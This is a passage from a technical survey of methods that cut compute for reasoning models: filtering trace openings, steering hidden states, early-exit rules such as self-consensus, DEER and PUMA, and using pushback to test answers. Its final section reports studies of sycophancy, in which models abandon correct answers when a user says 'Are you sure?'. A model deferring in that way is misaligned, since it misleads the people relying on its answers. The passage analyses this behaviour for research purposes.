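If the model writes 50 openings of 250 tokens each and extends 20 of them to 5,000 tokens each, it uses 107,500 tokens, 57% fewer than the 250,000 needed to finish all 50. Grouping the openings takes only milliseconds.

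Jindal and colleagues tested six models, including DeepSeek distillations with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. In the main experiments with 51 openings, PoLR saved 27% to 60% of the tokens. Accuracy usually stayed within two points of full voting, but QwQ's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 76.7% to 66.7%, a loss of three problems out of 30.

Most of the saving is available without grouping, because 51 traces are more than the vote needs. The table compares PoLR with ordinary votes over fewer traces, using averages of the published results. Each change is relative to a vote over all 51:

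| Method | Tokens saved | GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoLR | about half | −0.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Vote over 31 traces | about 39% | −0.3 points | −0.5 points |
| Vote over 11 traces | about 78% | −0.7 points | +0.1 points |

PoLR has a small advantage on the larger benchmarks and none on the AIME. Adaptive Consistency, an older method that stops sampling once agreement is clear, needed fewer finished traces than PoLR in all six comparisons with a budget of 51. For QwQ on MATH-500, it finished about 5 traces per problem and PoLR about 23. But PoLR can write its traces in parallel, while Adaptive Consistency checks for agreement as they arrive.

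The grouping is also a weak predictor of which traces are right. On GSM8K, the association between a trace's group and its correctness was only about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits Ji and colleagues' finding that the first few tokens are mostly shared setup. Jindal and colleagues report a strong correlation between a group's size and its accuracy, but they measured accuracy by taking a vote within each group. A vote over more traces tends to be more accurate even if the individual traces are no better.

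### Reading the hidden states

The words in a trace may reveal less than the hidden states behind them. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, average a model's hidden states over each block of 500 tokens, which turns a trace into a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. Let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be the averages at one layer, $u = h_N - h_1$ the overall movement, and $v_n = h_n - h_{n-1}$ the movement between neighboring blocks. They calculate three latent-trajectory signals and average each over the layers:

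$$\text{net} = \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{N}, \qquad \text{cumulative} = \sum_{n=2}^{N}\lVert v_n\rVert, \qquad \text{aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\frac{v_n\cdot u}{\lVert v_n\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

A two-dimensional path might go three units east and then four units north. It ends five units from its start, so with three blocks its net change is 5/3. Its cumulative change is 7, and its aligned change is 0.7. A straight path of the same net distance would have a cumulative change of 5 and an aligned change of 1. Correct traces tended to be more direct, with higher net and aligned change and lower cumulative change.

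The tests used three models with about 14 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME and route-planning problems. The signals had average AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for measures of confidence in the final answer. This comparison appears to combine traces from different problems. Net and cumulative change favor short traces, so some of their success may come from separating easy problems, which models solve in fewer tokens, from hard ones.

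Vilas and colleagues used the signals to select answers in two ways. In the first, the model writes up to five traces, one at a time, and accepts the first whose signal passes a threshold. If none passes, it takes a vote. This used 48% fewer tokens than always voting over five traces and raised accuracy by 2.6 points on average. The largest gain, 14.1 points on the AIME, amounts to about four problems. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.4 to +2.2 points.

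In the second, the model writes the first 2,000 tokens of five traces, and a small trained classifier picks one to finish. This used 61% fewer tokens, and it was more accurate than the five-trace vote in seven of nine settings. But the early signals were only moderately informative. Their AUROC passed 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens and generally rose as the traces grew longer.

*Look Before You Leap* (Kingetsu, Yokoo and colleagues, 2026) checks the hidden states much more often. The model drafts four branches of ten tokens, and the software scores them by how the hidden states change from layer to layer. The software keeps the longest opening segment of a draft that passes a threshold, and the model continues from there. With Qwen3-8B, the method scored 0.5 to 2.7 points higher than a vote over four traces on 100-problem samples of GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Across the tests on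 these benchmarks, generation was 2.6 to 7.9 times faster.

Representation consistency uses hidden states to compare finished responses, so it saves no writing. In *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025), each answer $a$ receives the score

$$V_a = \lambda \cdot \text{consistency}_a + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{frequency}_a$$

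An answer's frequency is its share of the responses. Its consistency is the average similarity between the hidden states of the responses that choose it, measured just before the model states its choice. Suppose seven of twelve responses choose A with a consistency of 0.70, and five choose B with a consistency of 0.90. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.66, so B is selected even though fewer responses chose it.

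Jiang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. On questions where the responses disagreed, average accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.8 points, depending on the model, and by up to 4 points in individual settings. They used half of the questions to tune $\lambda$ and choose the layer. A version that first converts the hidden states into more interpretable features gained about as much. Its consistency scores usually agreed with a judge model about which group of responses was more coherent, while the original version's scores often agreed with the judge only slightly more than half the time. The coherence that the judge model rated therefore does not seem to explain the gains. The researchers acknowledge that a systematic error may also produce consistent hidden states.

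All these methods need access to the model's internal activations, which rules out most commercial models for outside users.

### Using a second model as a judge

A reward model is a separate model trained to rate reasoning. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole answer, while a process reward model scores each step, and the lowest step score is often used as the score for the full response. A reward model can detect errors that the original model repeats confidently, but it needs training data and can make its own mistakes.

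Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, used a process reward model to filter openings. The reasoning model writes 64 openings of 512 tokens, the reward model scores each one, and the reasoning model finishes only the best 16. A vote then decides the answer. They compared this with voting over all 64 traces and over 16 unfiltered ones, averaging accuracy over three mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond:

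| Model | 64 traces | 16 unfiltered | 16 filtered | Tokens used with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.2% | 39.1% | 41.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.2% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8% | 65.6% | 68.9% | 28% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 57.6% | 55.9% | 57.9% | 29% |
| Magistral-Small | 79.2% | 77.5% | 78.4% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 27% |

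Most of the 70% saving comes from finishing fewer traces. The filter adds about two points over 16 unfiltered traces, with nearly the same compute. Almost all of that gain is in mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, the average difference was only 0.4 points, perhaps because the reward model specializes in mathematics.

A 72-billion-parameter reward model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one, and neither did an outcome reward model. Openings of 256 tokens gave worse results than longer ones, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge. Qwen3-8B needed 37% of the original running time, including the time spent loading and running the reward model.

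Liao and colleagues justify the filter with an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. They took AIME questions that the model sometimes got right and made it answer from its first reasoning step alone. The full trace ended correctly 79.7% of the time when that answer was correct and 39.7% of the time when it was wrong. But the first step continued until the model switched to another approach, so it could contain a whole attempt at the problem. The result therefore does not show that the first 512 tokens are equally informative.

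They also tested whether models recover from a bad start. They took a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and gave it to each model as its first step, either as it was or with the remaining mentions of the answer changed by 1 or 10. The error lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5%, but the 32-billion-parameter version's only from 100% to 85.8%. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%, and the largest Qwen3 model from 100% to 78.7%. Larger models recovered more often, so a poor opening is a weaker reason to discard their traces.

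### Steering a trace instead of dropping it

Selection discards a weak continuation, while activation steering tries to improve it. In its basic form, software adds a vector $v$ to a hidden state $h$ as the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector usually represents the difference between two kinds of behavior, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

In *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed thousands of reasoning traces and found that models can get locked into flawed patterns, some common across models and others specific to one. They call this reasoning drift, although it describes a model that is stuck more than one that keeps changing its answer. They built a library of vectors by contrasting transitions between different functions in the reasoning, and applied them during generation to push the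 model away from the flawed patterns. This raised accuracy, including on kinds of tasks they had not used to build the vectors.

Steering needs only one trace, so the software doesn't write candidates that it later discards. But steering requires access to the model's internals, and the vectors probably need rebuilding for each new model because some of the patterns are model-specific. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) intervenes more narrowly, on a small set of neurons whose activity predicts correct reasoning.

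Other work places the critical moments later than the opening. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) finds that failures tend to emerge around transitions, such as the change from calculating to checking, and uses sudden jumps in the hidden states to look for them. Zhu, Zhang and Yu (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, use the model's uncertainty to find critical transitions and redirect the reasoning there. A filter that reads only the first few hundred tokens cannot catch a failure that begins later.

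### Correct traces with unpromising openings

Early selection can raise accuracy while discarding most of the correct traces. On the hardest questions in Liao and colleagues' experiment, the model ended correctly 56.7% of the time after a correct first step and 14.0% of the time after a wrong one. If these rates applied to a question with a Pass@1 of 20%, about 14 of every 100 traces would start correctly, and 8 of those would end correctly. Another 12 would start wrong and recover. A perfect filter on first steps would discard those 12, but 57% of the remaining traces would be correct, so the vote would probably improve.

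The trade-off is worse when the filter favors common openings over correct ones. In one of the AIME problems that QwQ got wrong under PoLR, 32 of 51 traces led to the right answer, enough to win an ordinary vote. Only 9 of the 20 traces in the largest group were correct. Another group had 11 correct traces out of 13, but PoLR never finished them. Across the whole 2025 AIME, 66.1% of the traces in the largest group were correct, compared with 67.9% of all traces.

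Kingetsu and colleagues point out that methods that keep only the most probable partial texts can drop the correct branch, because a correct arithmetic step often has a lower probability than fluent but wrong prose. Their gate scored 77.8% and 70.7% on the two AIME sets, below the 80.3% and 72.8% of a four-trace vote. They suggest that such difficult problems benefit from a wider range of strategies.

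A more lenient filter reduces this risk but saves fewer tokens. The version of DeepConf that aims to drop only the least confident tenth of traces saved between 19% and 59% of the tokens, and its accuracy was at most 0.9 points below that of majority voting.

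## Whether a settled answer means the reasoning is finished

Reasoning models often keep writing after they reach an answer. They check the calculation, try a second method or restate the result. Software could save those tokens by ending the trace once the answer has settled, a technique researchers call early exit.

Software can check whether an answer has settled by interrupting the reasoning trace at intervals and making the model state its current answer. Each forced answer is called a probe, and agreement among the probes of one unfinished trace is called self-consensus. Researchers disagree about whether self-consensus shows that the model has finished reasoning.

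### Answers that stop changing before the end

Models often settle on their final answer well before a reasoning trace ends, as Liu and Wang found in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025). They cut traces after every sentence, forced an answer from each prefix, and looked for the sentence after which the answer never changed. If that is the seventh of ten sentences, the trace has a convergence ratio of 0.7.

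Liu and Wang reported that models typically converged after about 60% of the steps on mathematics problems. Their results for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation suggest later convergence on hard problems. The most common convergence point was near 0% of the steps on factual questions, about 80% on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 90% on GPQA Diamond and the AIME. They left the 60% figure out of the conference version's abstract.

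Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their tokens after first reaching their final answer. This is a loose measure of when the answer settles, because the answer can change and change back afterward.

Both measurements look back from the end of a finished trace. Software that must decide in the middle can see that the answer has not changed recently, but not whether it will change later. Liu and Wang's own stopping rule shows how much this matters. It ends the trace when several consecutive sentences lead to the same answer. The table gives its accuracy with the 32-billion-parameter model, along with that of a learned rule:

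| Benchmark | Full trace | Stop on agreement | Tokens saved | Learned rule | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (factual) | 35.0% | 38.4% | 37% | 38.0% | 48% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18% | 86.8% | 33% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 75% | 90.0% | 17% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% | 77% | 30.3% | 18% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% | – | – |

Stopping on agreement worked on factual questions but failed badly on difficult ones. Liu and Wang acknowledge that agreement may be too shallow a signal for complex reasoning. Their learned rule uses a small network to predict from the model's hidden states whether the answer will change again. On the harder problems, this rule saved fewer tokens than stopping on agreement but lost far less accuracy.

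### Probing frozen traces

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) ran the most thorough test of self-consensus in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. They had each model write a complete trace, stored it, and probed its prefixes separately. The probes could not affect the reasoning, so every stopping rule was tested on the same traces. Each probe added a short request for a final answer and allowed up to 32 tokens for the reply.

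Mo and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation attempt each of the 500 MATH-500 problems three times, and probed it for an answer every 64 tokens. They looked for the first three consecutive probes that gave the same answer without hedging words such as "wait", and found them in 1,477 of the 1,500 traces. The agreed answer was correct 50.5% of the time, while the same traces reached the correct answer 90.7% of the time when they ran to completion.

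They repeated the measurement with a second model, Qwen3-8B, and two competition benchmarks added, this time ignoring hedging words. Half of the first agreements, meaning three matching probes, came within the first tenth of the trace. Of the agreed answers, 27.5% were correct, compared with 85.2% of the answers at completion. Agreement that first formed between 40% and 60% of the way through was correct 77% of the time, but few traces took that long to agree.

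One problem gave the sine of an angle and asked for the cosine of a related angle. The model answered 0 at each of the first 27 probes, up to token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace. It then returned mostly stray option letters before settling on the correct answer, −24/25, for the last seven probes. In hindsight, the trace converged nearly nine-tenths of the way through. Even a rule that required 24 matching probes would have stopped it much earlier and returned 0.

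Agreement among the last five probes also provided little information about which answers were right, although Mo and colleagues say that agreement tracks correctness once a trace has finished. When those probes were unanimous, the answer was correct 90.4% of the time, which is no higher than the accuracy of completed traces in general. Answers were correct more often (97.8%) in the 186 traces where every probe agreed, perhaps because their problems were easy.

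### What a forced answer measures

A probe makes the model produce an answer even if it has barely begun the problem, so the answer may be a placeholder that the model would never have written on its own. To test this, Mo and colleagues probed the same prefixes with two differently worded requests. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third.

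If the model had already settled on a wrong answer, both requests should usually have produced it. The large early difference between their answers suggests that many early answers depend on how the request is worded. Neither wording was clearly better, since both produced correct answers about equally often.

Two annotators also classified 134 cases in which the probes had agreed on a wrong answer:

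- In 56.7%, the model had not yet converged on any answer.
- In 24.6%, it had settled on a wrong answer.
- In 18.7%, the agreement came from the format of the probe.

A question about what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches is an example of the last kind. It had no answer options, yet every probe from token 384 to 1,600 returned the letter D. The correct answer, 1/8, appeared only at the final probe.

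These proportions come from an exploratory run with one model, a short agreement window and a limit of 3,072 tokens. Unfinished answers are especially common under those conditions, so the proportions may not hold for stricter rules.

### Searching for a safe stopping rule

Requiring more matching probes before stopping should remove many placeholders. The next table shows what happened when Mo and colleagues varied only that number, using traces from both models on all three benchmarks:

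| Matching probes required | Tokens saved | Stops on an answer the trace later abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 60.3% |
| 3 | 76% | 33.7% |
| 5 | 60% | 20.5% |
| 12 | 32% | 10.6% |
| 24 | 13% | 7.0% |
| 30 | 8% | 7.2% |

With 12 matching probes, 216 stops were premature. In 155 of them, the rule kept a wrong answer that the rest of the trace would have corrected. In another 45, both the early and the final answers were wrong. In the other 16, the rule kept a correct answer that the model would have lost by continuing.

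Over 90% of these traces ended correctly, so most changes were bound to be for the worse. The total is therefore more informative than the ratio. The rule stopped 2,045 traces and lost a net 139 correct answers, about 7% of its stops. These counts exclude traces that ran out of tokens. Counting those as wrong raises the number of rescued answers from 16 to 57 but still leaves a clear net loss.

Mo and colleagues then searched for any version of self-consensus that was accurate and also saved computation. They tried 3,520 rules, which varied the number of recent probes, the share that had to match, the spacing between probes, the minimum length before a stop, and filters for hedging and implausible answers. They preregistered the rules and three standards, but in their own repository rather than with an outside registry.

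The strictest standard allowed accuracy to fall by one percentage point and required a rule to save at least 10% of the tokens. The other two allowed losses of 2 and 3.5 points but required savings of 20% and 30%. A rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed.

No rule met any of the standards. Forty rules lost no more than one point, but none of them saved more than 0.2% of the tokens. The smallest loss for saving 10% was 2.7 points, and for saving 30% it was 11.8.

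The complete failure depends partly on how the test weighted the problems. For each seed, the selection set had only six AIME problems and eight from the AMC, an easier competition, but each group counted as much as 100 problems from MATH-500. When Mo and colleagues weighted every problem equally, still no rule passed, but the best one within the one-point limit saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%.

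The result also varied between sets of problems. On the training problems, 478 rules met the strictest standard, and 364 of those also met it on the final test problems. None met it on the set that Mo and colleagues had committed to use for selection. A workable rule may therefore exist for a particular set of problems, but their experiment gave no reliable way to choose one.

They also tested CertaIndex, an existing method that stops after three matching probes without hedging. At its default setting, it used 77% to 90% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell by 56 to 70 points. CertaIndex's developers had tested this use of it on an easier benchmark, where answers settle sooner.

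### Why DEER passed

The same experiment included DEER, which Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. DEER waits until the model writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks the boundary between two lines of thought. It replaces that word with a request for an answer and calculates the model's confidence in the $n$ tokens of its reply:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\max_{v}\,p_t(v)$$

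Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. If the most probable tokens in a two-token answer have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, the confidence is 0.97. DEER ends the reasoning if the confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it discards the trial answer and the model resumes reasoning from where it stopped.

In the 2026 conference version, Yang and colleagues tested 11 models on 10 benchmarks. On average, DEER shortened traces by 19% to 80% and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5 points, depending on the setting.

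DEER met all three standards on Mo and colleagues' frozen traces. Its most accurate passing version used 28.2% fewer tokens and lost 0.33 points. DEER also met them on two models that were not used in the selection.

DEER differs from self-consensus in what it measures and where it measures it. Mo and colleagues separated the two by also testing agreement at DEER's boundaries and confidence at regular intervals:

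| Measure | Position | Largest saving with at most 1 point lost | Accuracy change when saving 10% | When saving 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Regular intervals | 0.2% | −2.7 | −6.2 |
| Agreement | Boundaries | 3.9% | −3.8 | −10.2 |
| Confidence | Regular intervals | 13.9% | +0.7 | −3.1 |
| Confidence | Boundaries | 28.3% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Using confidence improved accuracy at both kinds of position. Moving the agreement test to the boundaries lowered its accuracy at these savings, although it allowed slightly larger savings within the one-point limit. The boundaries mainly helped DEER probe less often and at better times.

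Confidence helps because agreement shows only which answer is most probable. Suppose a model gives the placeholder 0 a probability of 40% and every alternative less than 20%. Probes that always take the top answer could return 0 repeatedly, and a rule based on agreement would eventually accept it. A confidence rule with a threshold of 99% would let the model continue reasoning.

The confidence threshold has to be very high. In the same experiment, DEER lost 0.33 points at a threshold of 0.995, 1.03 at 0.99, 5.9 at 0.95 and 11.4 at 0.90. This helps to explain why Min and colleagues got much worse results with a confidence rule. They tested a threshold of 0.95 after every reasoning step and found that 44% of the first exits had a wrong answer. When the rule was three matching answers in a row, 64% of the first exits were wrong. The full traces later corrected 42% of the errors from the confidence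 rule and 55% of those from the matching rule.

Min and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and concluded that tuning the threshold could not solve the problem. Mo and colleagues' two most accurate passing versions used higher thresholds, so the studies are compatible.

DEER has other weaknesses. Some models, including the Qwen3 family, reach high confidence scores too early, so DEER also requires them to end their reasoning on their own after the trial answer. On MATH-500, *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) found that this requirement alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence threshold alone. The trial answers also use extra tokens. In Min and colleagues' tests with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, DEER used 31% more tokens than full reasoning.

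### Combining agreement with other evidence

Min and colleagues proposed PUMA, which considers stopping only when the reasoning has begun to repeat itself. A small embedding model, trained to recognize redundant steps, turns each step into a list of numbers. If the latest step is similar enough to the previous one, PUMA asks for a trial answer $A_1$ and calculates the model's confidence in it, $C_1$. At the next redundant step, it asks again. It ends the trace if three conditions hold:

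$$C_1 > 0.98, \qquad A_2 = A_1, \qquad C_2 \ge C_1 - 0.03$$

Suppose a model finds an answer of 42 and starts to check it by another method. The new method is not redundant, so PUMA does not prompt the model for an answer. If the check succeeds and the model then restates it twice, PUMA prompts it for an answer after each restatement. PUMA stops the reasoning if both answers are 42 and the confidence is, say, 0.99 and 0.98. A second rule can end very long, repetitive traces even if they fail these tests.

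PUMA used an average of 26% fewer tokens across five models and five benchmarks, with about the same accuracy as full reasoning. Min and colleagues also removed its parts one at a time. With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, the results were as follows:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | 0% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| PUMA without the redundancy test | 56.1% | 46.0% |
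| PUMA without the agreement test | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| PUMA without the confidence test | 53.7% | 55.3% |

Agreement seems useful as one check among several, although removing the confidence test worsened results more than removing the agreement check. This is consistent with Mo and colleagues' conclusion, which applies only to agreement used alone. The differences are uncertain because two of the five equally weighted benchmarks had only 30 problems each. PUMA's apparent improvement over full reasoning came from about four AIME problems, while its accuracy fell by 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 2 points on OlympiadBench.

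Other methods disturb the reasoning before judging whether it is stable. *SABER* (2026) tests whether the reasoning withstands adversarial changes and ends it once its stability score is high enough. *Prune to Probe* (2026) temporarily alters internal activations associated with continuing to reason. It warns against using the result to verify an answer, since the method can preserve a mistake or prevent its correction.

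An operator can also set a limit in advance on the share of questions that full reasoning would answer correctly but early exit would not. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, use sample questions to certify which stopping rules stay within this limit, then choose the one that uses the fewest tokens. Across four models and five benchmarks, neither learned rules nor fixed token budgets were always better. On free-form mathematics with Qwen3 and a 5% limit, the learned rule's token savings were 10 to 17 percentage points higher than a fixed budget's, and its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of full reasoning.

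Premature stopping remains a problem with newer models. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey that also tested existing methods, found that premature stopping was the main type of failure for most of those methods on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B. It accounted for a smaller share of failures with DEER and, more surprisingly, with answer convergence. The weakness of agreement as a stopping rule may therefore depend on the model and the implementation.

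### The movement beneath an answer

A series of forced answers shows only one answer at each point. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) instead used regenerated endings to estimate the answer distribution $p_k$ at successive points $k$ of a trace. They call the series $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_K$ an answer-distribution trajectory.

They describe a trajectory by four properties. Exploration is the number of answers still in serious contention, which they calculate from the entropy of the distribution. Revision counts changes in the leading answer and returns to earlier leaders. Motion measures how much probability moves between answers. Commitment is the point after which one answer always keeps a probability above a threshold, such as 80%. The formulas for exploration and motion are

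$$S_k = \exp\Big(-\sum_a p_k(a)\log p_k(a)\Big), \qquad J_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|p_{k+1}(a)-p_k(a)\big|$$

If two answers are equally likely and the rest are impossible, $S_k$ is 2. If 30 percentage points move from one answer to another, $J_k$ is 0.3. The sum of all the $J_k$ is the length of the path.

Consider an invented example. A straight fence is 30 meters long, with a post every 3 meters and one at each end. It has 11 posts, but a model that divides 30 by 3 will answer 10. Suppose its trajectory is as follows:

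| Point | 11 (right) | 10 | 9 | Leading answer | Answers in contention ($S_k$) | Movement from previous point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 10 | 2.5 | – |
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 10 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 11 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 10 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 11 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

On average, about two answers are in contention. The leading answer changes three times, twice back to one that had led before. The path length is 1.3 and the distance between the first and last distributions is 0.7, so the directness is 0.54 (0.7 / 1.3), where 1 would mean no backtracking. With an 80% threshold, the model commits at point 4, or 80% of the way through.

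Points 0 and 2 have exactly the same entropy but different leading answers, so a method that tracks only the model's uncertainty could not distinguish between them.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also classify traces by when the correct answer leads and whether the trace ends correctly. The fence example is a rescue. There are eight types:

| Type | When the correct answer leads | Final answer |
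|---|---|---|
| Stable success | Throughout | Right |
| Detour success | At the start and end, but not throughout | Right |
| Rescue | Not at the start, but at the end | Right |
| Fragile success | Not at the end | Right |
| Never discovered | Never | Wrong |
| Escape | At the start, but not at the end | Wrong |
| Failed rescue | Only for a time in between | Wrong |
| Stochastic miss | At the end | Wrong |

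The model draws its final answer at random from the last distribution, so that answer isn't always the most probable one. This is why a fragile success or a stochastic miss can occur.

Early exit can prevent a rescue or a detour success if it stops the trace while a wrong answer leads, but it can also prevent an escape or a failed rescue if the correct answer leads. Mo and colleagues counted 155 prevented corrections and 16 saved answers, which suggests that early exit did harm much more often than it helped in their traces, although they used forced answers rather than sampled endings.

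Early exit doesn't reduce accuracy when the correct answer is never the leading candidate, because the final answer would be wrong anyway. But such a trace can have the same pattern of exploration, motion and commitment as a stable success.

An escape also does not prove that extra reasoning did harm. If 60% of the endings sampled at the start are correct, about 40% of the traces will end wrong even if further reasoning has no systematic effect. Likewise, the correct answer in the fence example starts with a 30% share, so some traces will reach it by chance.

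The study covered 16 open-weight models and four benchmarks, with at most 600 tokens per trace. Models with similar accuracy often had different mixtures of the eight types. The most accurate combinations of model and benchmark tended to have fewer answers in contention, fewer changes in the leading answer and earlier commitment. For most measures, though, traces from the same model on the same benchmark varied more than the averages did between models or benchmarks.

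Sampling error probably accounts for some of the measured movement. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used 16 endings at each point. If two answers each have a constant true share of 50%, two samples of 16 endings will still differ by 14 percentage points on average. Over the 38 intervals of a 600-token trace, this would add about 5.3 to the path length without any real movement.

The method also needs 624 extra endings for a trace of that length, which takes far too much computation for deciding when to stop. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues have not tested whether trajectories can improve accuracy, and call this an open question.

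### Why repeated probes are weaker evidence

Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when it comes from separate attempts. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its traces and one particular wrong answer in 20%. A single trace that ends in one of these answers is three times as likely to be right as wrong. If three independent traces all agree on one of them, the odds that it is right rise to $0.6^3 : 0.2^3$, or 27 to 1.

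Three probes of one trace are not independent evidence. A probe at token 1,664 shares 96% of its reasoning with a probe at token 1,600. If the extra 64 tokens don't change the model's leaning, the second probe will repeat the first answer, whether it is right or wrong. If this always happened, three matching probes would be no more informative than one.

Regenerated endings, the basis of prefix consistency, fall between these cases because they share a prefix but contain newly sampled reasoning. At point 1 in the fence example, probes that take the most probable answer might return 10 every time. Ten regenerated endings would typically give 10 seven times, 11 twice and 9 once, which shows the answer could still change. Regenerating endings requires more computation, because each ending may take hundreds or thousands of tokens, while a probe in Mo and colleagues' experiment took at most 32.

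Independent traces share only the problem and the model, so comparing them can reveal a mistake made anywhere in a single trace, but not a misreading that recurs in nearly every trace.

Mo and colleagues did not vary the dependence between probes directly, so this part of their explanation rests mainly on argument. They suggest making the test stricter by requiring two differently worded probes to agree, which would take little extra computation. This could block many premature stops in the first tenth of a trace, where such probes disagreed 54% of the time. They have not yet tested how much accuracy it would preserve or how many tokens it would save.

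## Whether an answer that survives pushback is better reasoned

Another way to test an answer is to dispute it without offering new evidence. A model may keep its answer because it reasoned soundly or because it is just repeating its first response. If it changes its answer, it may have found a mistake or may be deferring to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Pushback can help select answers only if right answers survive it more often than wrong ones.

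### Pushback as a correction and as a filter

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test of pushback, the FlipFlop experiment, on ten models now several generations old. Each model answered questions from seven classification tasks and then received one of five challenges, such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%.

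Even so, all ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its initial accuracy was 88.4%, so out of 1,000 answers, the challenge would change about 92 right ones and 35 wrong ones. Accuracy would fall by almost six points even if all 35 wrong answers became right. But of the 873 answers that survived, 91% would be right, slightly more than the original 88.4%.

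Pushback can therefore lower a model's accuracy and still work as a filter, although this filter discards 13% of the answers to gain about two points. Even that gain may not hold when choosing among answers to one problem, because the flip rates combine easy and hard questions.

### How survival changes the odds

Let $s_C$ be the probability that a right answer survives the challenge and $s_W$ the probability that a wrong one does. Survival changes the odds that an answer is right as follows:

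$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{s_C}{s_W}$$

For GPT-4 in the FlipFlop experiment, the ratio is 0.896 / 0.697, or about 1.3. If right and wrong answers survive equally often, the ratio is 1 and survival provides no information about whether an answer is right, however rarely the model changes its answers.

Consider an invented example. A model writes 44 traces for one problem. The right answer appears in 20 of them and the same wrong answer in the other 24. The software challenges each answer once and counts only the survivors:

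| How the model responds | Right answers that change | Wrong answers that change | Right answers left | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never changes an answer | 0% | 0% | 20 | 24 |
| It changes both equally often | 25% | 25% | 15 | 18 |
| It changes wrong answers more often | 20% | 50% | 16 | 12 |
| It changes right answers more often | 40% | 25% | 12 | 18 |

The right answer wins only if the model changes wrong answers more often than right ones. If it changes right answers more often, the challenge increases the wrong answer's lead from four to six. The model changes a similar number of answers in both cases, 16 of 44 in the first and 14 of 44 in the second, so readers cannot tell from an overall flip rate, which many studies report, whether a challenge was useful or harmful.

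If there are only two possible answers, the threshold for prefix consistency also applies here, with survival rates replacing reproduction rates. At the rates in the third row, the threshold $s_W/(s_C+s_W)$ is about 38%, so the right answer would win, given enough traces, if more than that share of them reached it.

### Measures that do not settle the question

Some studies report separate figures for right and wrong answers but still do not measure how often each survives. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that under pushback, two small models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. Pushback was clearly a poor way to correct these models, but the figures do not show how often wrong answers survived, because the second pair leaves out wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers.

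*Jagged Judges* (2026) tested models that grade other texts. Under most levels of pressure, 56% to 63% of the changes moved away from the correct verdict, depending on the conditions. At the strongest level, 70% did. These shares depend on how many verdicts were right initially. Suppose a judge starts with 80 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones, and changes 12 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Then 60% of its changes are for the worse, even though it changed 40% of its wrong verdicts and only 15% of its right ones.

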